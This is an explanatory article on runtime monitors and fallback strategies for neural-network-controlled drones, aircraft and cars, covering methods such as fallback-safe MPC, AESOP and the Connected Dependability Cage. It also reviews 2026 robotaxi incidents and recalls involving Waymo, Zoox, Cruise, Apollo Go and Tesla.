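A later system for avoiding other aircraft also checks the backup. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a design in which a neural network and a conventional planner each propose a route. The software predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The demonstrations included a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. Checking both routes is safer than always trusting the backup, because a route that avoids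 another aircraft may lead into a storm.

NASA has also tested run-time assurance on real drones. Ancel (2024) describes a flight campaign in which onboard software detected and assessed hazards and, in one set of tests, then commanded manoeuvres to reduce the risk.

### Keeping a recovery route open

A Simplex monitor needs the machine's position and speed, but that information may come from the network that is failing. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes an aircraft whose network was trained to follow a runway in clear morning weather. In each of 20 simulated runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's errors grew immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway.

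The paper's solution builds on *model predictive control* (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The fallback-safe version adds a second plan:

1. *Set an error bound.* In one drone simulation, a position estimate counts as reliable if it lies within a 10-centimetre box around the true position.
2. *Define recovery sets.* These are conditions in which the robot can stay safe without the failed perception system. A drone that has landed in an empty field is in a recovery set, because it no longer needs to detect obstacles.
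3. *Make two plans.* One pursues the mission. The other reaches a recovery set within a fixed time, using only measurements that don't depend on the network.
4. *Share the first action.* Both plans must begin with the same action, and the robot carries out only that action before planning again.
5. *Respond to an alarm.* The robot follows the rest of its latest fallback plan and then stays in the recovery set.

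In mathematical terms, let R_k be the set of all states the robot could be in after *k* steps of the fallback plan, given the possible wind and perception errors. The controller requires

R_k ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T, R_(T+1) ⊆ X_R, and u = u_F

where X is the set of safe states, X_R is a recovery set, and u and u_F are the first actions of the two plans. Because the first actions are the same, the robot can take one step of its mission and still have the rest of the fallback plan available if perception fails during that step.

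In a test of the method, a simulated drone had to cross a road. It could land on either side but not on the road. Using the method, the drone kept a landing on the near side available, slowed down, and crossed only when it found a plan that could reach the far side. A drone with another controller flew normally, looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and came down on the road.

The drone in this test had a perfect monitor, but a real one has to be calibrated on recorded perception failures. Keeping the risk of a safety violation at or below 5% requires failures from at least 20 separate trajectories. With fewer, the monitor has to raise an alarm all the time. Loosening the error bound triggers the fallback less often, but it also makes the robot more cautious even when perception is working.

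### A fast detector and a slow decision

Fallback-safe MPC works without identifying the cause of an alarm, but the best response may depend on that cause. For example, a drone's camera may accurately locate a rooftop landing pad when the building is on fire and landing would be unsafe. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a language model to judge how the drone should respond. Their system, AESOP, keeps the drone safe while the language model runs.

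AESOP first uses a small model to convert a description of the scene into a list of numbers, then compares that list with those of stored scenes from normal operation. This check can run 20 times a second on the drone's onboard computer. If no stored scene is similar, AESOP uses a large language model to choose whether to continue or switch to a particular fallback, such as landing in a field or a car park.

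Meanwhile, the controller plans a route to each available fallback. These routes must be identical for as long as the language model could take to answer. The drone follows this shared part first, so every fallback is still available when the answer arrives. In practice, the drone usually slows down.

The researchers compared three controllers in 500 simulated scenarios and measured how often the drone reached the fallback that the language model had chosen:

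| Controller | Drone reached the chosen fallback |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after detecting danger | 15% |
| Fallback-safe MPC, ignoring the language model's delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models for a test on a real drone, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The simulated drone averaged about 2.5 metres per second, so it would fly less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Its controller planned only four seconds ahead, so it could not have waited for GPT-4.

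A drone may also choose the wrong fallback, even if it can reach it. In a separate test on written descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous situations and 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 82% and 28%. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a drone still needs a default action in case the answer comes late or not at all.

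### Reducing functions in stages

After an alarm, a machine can keep operating with reduced functions instead of stopping completely. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose a car whose functions are reduced in stages, with a separate monitor for each kind of problem.

The *function monitor* compares several neural networks that detect objects with different sensors. It considers only objects inside a safety zone, whose size depends on the car's speed, steering and braking distance. If one network disagrees with the majority, the car stops using that network's output.

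If the *anomaly monitor* detects an unfamiliar scene, the car switches from all its neural networks to a simpler program that groups nearby lidar points and matches them to basic shapes, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. The car can then continue with restrictions or come to a controlled stop. If the car can't resolve the problem, a remote operator takes over, and the car resumes control only after the operator confirms that it can.

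The researchers tested both monitors in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. They first put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera network identified it as a truck, while the lidar network recognised no vehicle. When the poster entered the safety zone, the function monitor triggered an emergency stop. With only two networks there is no majority, so the monitor could detect the disagreement but not determine which network to trust.

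In the other test, an actor lay on the road. The anomaly monitor had not encountered a pedestrian in this position and triggered an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the system with data from this encounter, it recognised the person and raised no alarm in the same scene. This shows that data recorded during an alarm can improve the model, but not that the system would recognise other people lying on other roads.

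Both demonstrations relied on emergency stops, and Aslam and colleagues had not yet validated the switch to the simpler lidar program. The second scene would test that switch severely, because a person lying down may not match the shape the program uses to detect pedestrians.

*Conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts, turn several measures of confidence into an action. A certificate states what a component can guarantee while certain conditions hold. In the drones that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, one level of navigation requires accuracy within 0.5 metres. Navigation with help from nearby drones requires 0.75 metres, and camera-based navigation requires 1 metre. The drone combines its navigation level with a high, medium or low rating for its motors, communications and power supply. The result is one of five actions:

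- continue the mission and take on extra tasks
- continue the mission
- hold position
- return to base or land
- make an emergency landing

SafeML's output and the camera's condition determine whether camera-based navigation counts as available. A drone that encounters unfamiliar images can therefore lose this option and continue with GPS. Another certificate covers the whole team and redistributes a drone's task if that drone has to leave. The SESAME trial described earlier did not measure how often these rules led to the safest action.

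The thresholds also have to leave time for the response. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) uses the same 90% limit on the estimated probability of failure as the SESAME trial, for a drone that inspected power lines. It notes that the limit can vary with the time needed to land. The drone flew about 50 metres above the ground, so a descent at 3 metres per second would take about 17 seconds. A 90% limit seems far too high for this purpose, since the drone would probably have failed before it began to land.

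### When the fallback has the same fault

A backup adds little safety if it fails in the same conditions as the main system. If the two systems each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of the main system's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as fog, they fail together about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often.

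These connections can be hard to spot. In the taxiing system, the GPS monitor depends indirectly on the camera. It estimates position by adding up velocities, so its errors accumulate, and the system corrects them by resetting the GPS position with the vision monitor's estimate. If glare hides the centreline and the vision monitor follows another painted line, the reset could pass that error on to the GPS monitor.

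The inertial monitor doesn't need a camera or satellites, but it quickly becomes inaccurate. A constant acceleration error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is only 0.01 metres per second squared, the position estimate is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The monitor can therefore guide an aircraft to a stop, but not along a whole taxiway.

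AESOP also has a shared component. In the test on a real drone, one object detector supplied the descriptions for both the fast check and the language model. If it misses a person on the landing site, neither stage has any information about that person. The car in the Connected Dependability Cage could face a similar problem. Its fallback and one of its neural networks both use lidar, so replacing the network doesn't help if the lidar is dirty.

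Fallback-safe MPC makes this assumption explicit. Its guarantee holds only if certain measurements stay accurate at all times. For the simulated drone, these were orientation and velocity from internal sensors. Engineers therefore have to show that whatever disables the camera does not affect those sensors.

A nearby machine can provide more independent information. In another SESAME demonstration, a drone received false data and had no GPS signal. Other drones located it with their own cameras and guided it to a safe landing. This method protects against a fault in one drone, but fog could obscure the view of every drone's camera.

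### Repeated switching and the return to normal

A score that moves back and forth across a threshold can make a machine switch repeatedly between normal operation and its fallback. A car that keeps braking and accelerating is hard for other drivers to predict. Switching between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each is stable alone. ConSerts could cause repeated switching if a drone's navigation accuracy varied between 0.45 and 0.55 metres, because the limit for one of the ConSerts levels is 0.5 metres.

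The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting a stricter threshold for returning to normal than for leaving it. For example, a car might slow down when its score exceeds 5 and speed up again only after the score has stayed below 3 for ten seconds. The wait has to be that long because successive frames are very similar, so a shorter wait would add little evidence.

The systems described here have different rules for returning to normal:

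| System | Rule for returning |
|---|---|
| Fallback-safe MPC | No return during the same run |
| Taxiing system | The network's input must resemble its training data again |
| AESOP | The language model must judge the anomaly harmless |
| Connected Dependability Cage, after a remote takeover | The operator must confirm |

Never returning to normal operation after an alarm prevents repeated switching, but it means a single false alarm ends the mission. AESOP's rule avoids this but could cause repeated delays. Once the language model has classified an object as harmless, the published algorithm resumes normal flight while the fast detector keeps running. If the object is still in view, the detector can raise another alarm and trigger the same query to the language model. Storing the classification for that object would prevent this, provided the drone queries the model again if the object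 moves or changes.

Before the learned controller takes over again, the system should check that the score is low, that the sensors work, and that a fallback would still be available after the switch. A low score alone isn't enough, because a car may have stopped in front of a blank wall that looks familiar, or a camera may have frozen on an ordinary image. If alarms keep recurring, the machine should stay in its fallback until someone finds the cause.

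## What driverless cars have done in unfamiliar conditions

Robotaxis carry passengers in many American and Chinese cities with nobody at the wheel, and the companies' US recall filings are public. In some recorded incidents, the car kept driving when it should have stopped. In others, it stopped where it blocked traffic or put people at risk, or it waited too long for human help. The filings rarely cover how the software works, and none of these incidents is evidence that a car had a statistical shift monitor or that one failed.

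### Cars that carried on

On 20 April 2026 an empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached a flooded road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept it away. The car needed a rule that made it stop, and an alarm about an unfamiliar scene would have added little because the car had already detected the hazard.

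Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This narrows the ODD, so the cars are less likely to have to assess floodwater, but it works only if Waymo knows where a flood is likely. The company was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

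Closed freeway lanes caused a longer series of incidents. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the Bay Area incidents: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Better detection of construction zones would help only with the first cause.

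Waymo recalled 3,871 cars and changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, but the problem returned. Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

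The patrol was carrying out a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across every lane with its lights on to hold back traffic, often so that workers can clear debris ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Police cars and open lanes are both ordinary sights on a freeway, and as with the semantic anomalies described earlier, the difficulty was in interpreting them together.

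California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV complained the new construction zone incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards before they can return.

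Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states. On 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes, before it had finished a remedy, and a separate recall over junctions where police direct traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

The recall over police-directed junctions followed a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A clear junction with no officer in view is an ordinary scene, so a monitor that scores each image separately might not have flagged it. The car needed to keep the officer's instruction in memory after the officer was hidden.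 Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

Waymo cars have also stopped for school buses and then driven off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation, from its December 2025 recall, that the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether that recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

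On 20 June 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, where emergency crews had not yet put out cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The hard braking suggests that the car detected something late, but the filing does not identify what.

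Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. It strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. The company found no other event of this kind in its records, so it had only one real example to check the fix against.

### Tesla's check on its own cameras

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla provides the most detailed public information about how a car checks its own perception. The crashes it covers did not involve driverless cars. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a driver assistance system, so a person must watch the road and take over when necessary.

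When Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone in 2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, which is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

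Tesla began developing an update to the check in June 2024. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA widened the inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents, and raised concerns about both the original and updated checks.

A letter that NHTSA sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), asks for most of the measurements that an engineer would want from a runtime monitor. They include:

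- the time from when an obscured area first comes into view until the system recognises it
- the time from recognition to the driver's alert
- the threshold for an alarm, and the reasons for any changes to it
- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases

The letter also includes a question about why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a correct and timely detection may not help if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

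In its letter, NHTSA names two versions of the check, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust their training data contained. This suggests that they are classifiers trained to recognise known conditions. Such a check differs from a shift monitor that compares new images with a reference set, and it could miss an obstruction that was not in its training data. NHTSA set a deadline of 12 August for Tesla's answers, but Tesla can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

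Waymo's and Zoox's filings on floods, construction zones and smoke do not give the recall, false alarm rate or detection delay of any monitor. When Waymo writes that a car "detected" flood water, the car could have used a network trained to recognise water, a rule about lidar returns or a test for unusual images. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the methods in earlier sections would have improved on what the cars already had.

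### Stops that caused harm or blocked the road

The best-known case of a fallback causing harm happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi programme.

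Pulling over after a crash usually makes the scene safer because it clears the traffic lane, but this car pulled over after misreading the situation. A car needs perception to reach a minimal risk condition, just as it does for ordinary driving, and after a collision its sensors may not show what is under the car.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, part of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan and stayed there. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries.

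A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. By this account, this triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, and several vehicles rear-ended stopped robotaxis. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that service had partly resumed in outlying districts.

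If the commentary is right, nothing unfamiliar had appeared on the road, and monitoring the cameras would not have prevented the stoppage. About a hundred cars became obstacles because of how they responded to one shared fault. According to the commentary, a draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, would require cars that lose their connection to rely on their onboard systems instead of remote help.

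Stationary cars can also be dangerous when a driver is present. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal American crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the public record does not show whether the software stopped the cars.

A stopped car sometimes has to move, even if that means breaking a rule. In San Diego, an empty Waymo became stuck on active railway tracks and reversed through the crossing barrier to avoid a train, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*. A fallback that only kept the car stopped would have left it in the train's path.

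A stop that is safe for the car may still obstruct others. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may have no collision to report, even though the delay could lead to a death.

### Who decides when a car asks for help

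A robotaxi that cannot resolve a situation can contact *remote assistance*, a team of people who view information from the car and help it continue. In 2026 seven companies described their arrangements in letters to the US senator Ed Markey. Futurism, drawing on reporting by Wired, explains how two of them divide the decisions:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| What the helper decides | Where a stuck car should go next | How to move the car, if other help has failed |
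| Who controls the steering and speed | The car's software | The helper, temporarily |
| Speed limit for direct remote control | Not applicable | 10 mph (16 km/h) |

Waymo's helpers can suggest a route around a blocked lane, but the software does the driving and keeps checking for obstacles. A delayed connection is therefore less dangerous than when a Tesla helper drives the car directly. At 10 mph, a half-second delay lets the Tesla travel another 2.2 metres before it responds to a command to brake. Tesla limits direct driving by helpers to rare cases but refused to disclose how often it happens, calling the information a trade secret, so nobody outside the company can judge how much the service depends on its helpers.

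Remote assistance also depends on the car recognising a problem. The cars that drove past closed ramps in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, so the signs could not trigger a request for help. As part of its June remedy, Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. A remote helper may get a car out safely, but only after the car has driven in among workers and equipment.

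Requests for human help can rise suddenly across a whole fleet. During a widespread power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

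A backlog can form when many cars request help at once. If each of 300 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, only two or three helpers are busy at a time on average. If a power cut makes all 300 cars send requests at once, a team of 20 needs seven and a half minutes to answer them, and each car may send another at the next junction where the traffic lights are out. Hiring enough people for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time, so the cars need a safe default that does not depend on an answer.

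Practical help can be even slower. In Wuhan, one passenger saw a message on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Other passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A field team cannot reach a hundred broken-down cars as quickly as it can reach one, particularly when those cars have blocked the roads.

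### Low crash rates and badly handled rare events

Waymo's overall crash record is good. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel by the time of the November freeway ban. Waymo calculates that they have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, according to an opinion article in Streetsblog.

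Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A low average crash rate can also hide a high rate in rare conditions. If human drivers had one crash per million miles everywhere, and 100,000 of every 100 million miles involved unfamiliar conditions, they would have 100 crashes over 100 million miles, with an average of 0.1 in unfamiliar conditions. A driverless fleet that had 18 crashes in familiar conditions and two in unfamiliar ones over the same distance would have 80% fewer crashes overall, but 20 times as many in unfamiliar conditions. Passengers would be safer on most trips, but people often exposed to the unfamiliar conditions, such as construction workers, could still have good reason to object.

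The average also depends on where Waymo lets its cars drive. The company began offering freeway rides only in 2025, so city streets probably account for most of its 271.3 million miles. Keeping cars away from floods or freeways can lower the crash rate without making the software better at handling them. Such restrictions are a sensible way to reduce harm, but the lower crash rate would be poor evidence for lifting them.

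Many of the incidents never enter crash statistics, so a regulator that waits for the crash rate to rise may not act until someone is hurt. Waymo reported no collisions in 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026. If those incidents were independent, that record would still be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incident, at 95% confidence. Three of the cars entered the same closure, so the evidence is weaker than 11 independent incidents would provide.

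Crash rates per mile also don't show how incidents cluster. Cars with identical software are especially likely to repeat one another's mistakes, though human drivers can also misread the same sign. Five Waymos entered construction zones in Phoenix in one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. In Wuhan, a hundred cars stalled on the same evening, and police had to help get the passengers out. Tow trucks and remote staff could have handled that many stalls routinely if they had been spread over a year.
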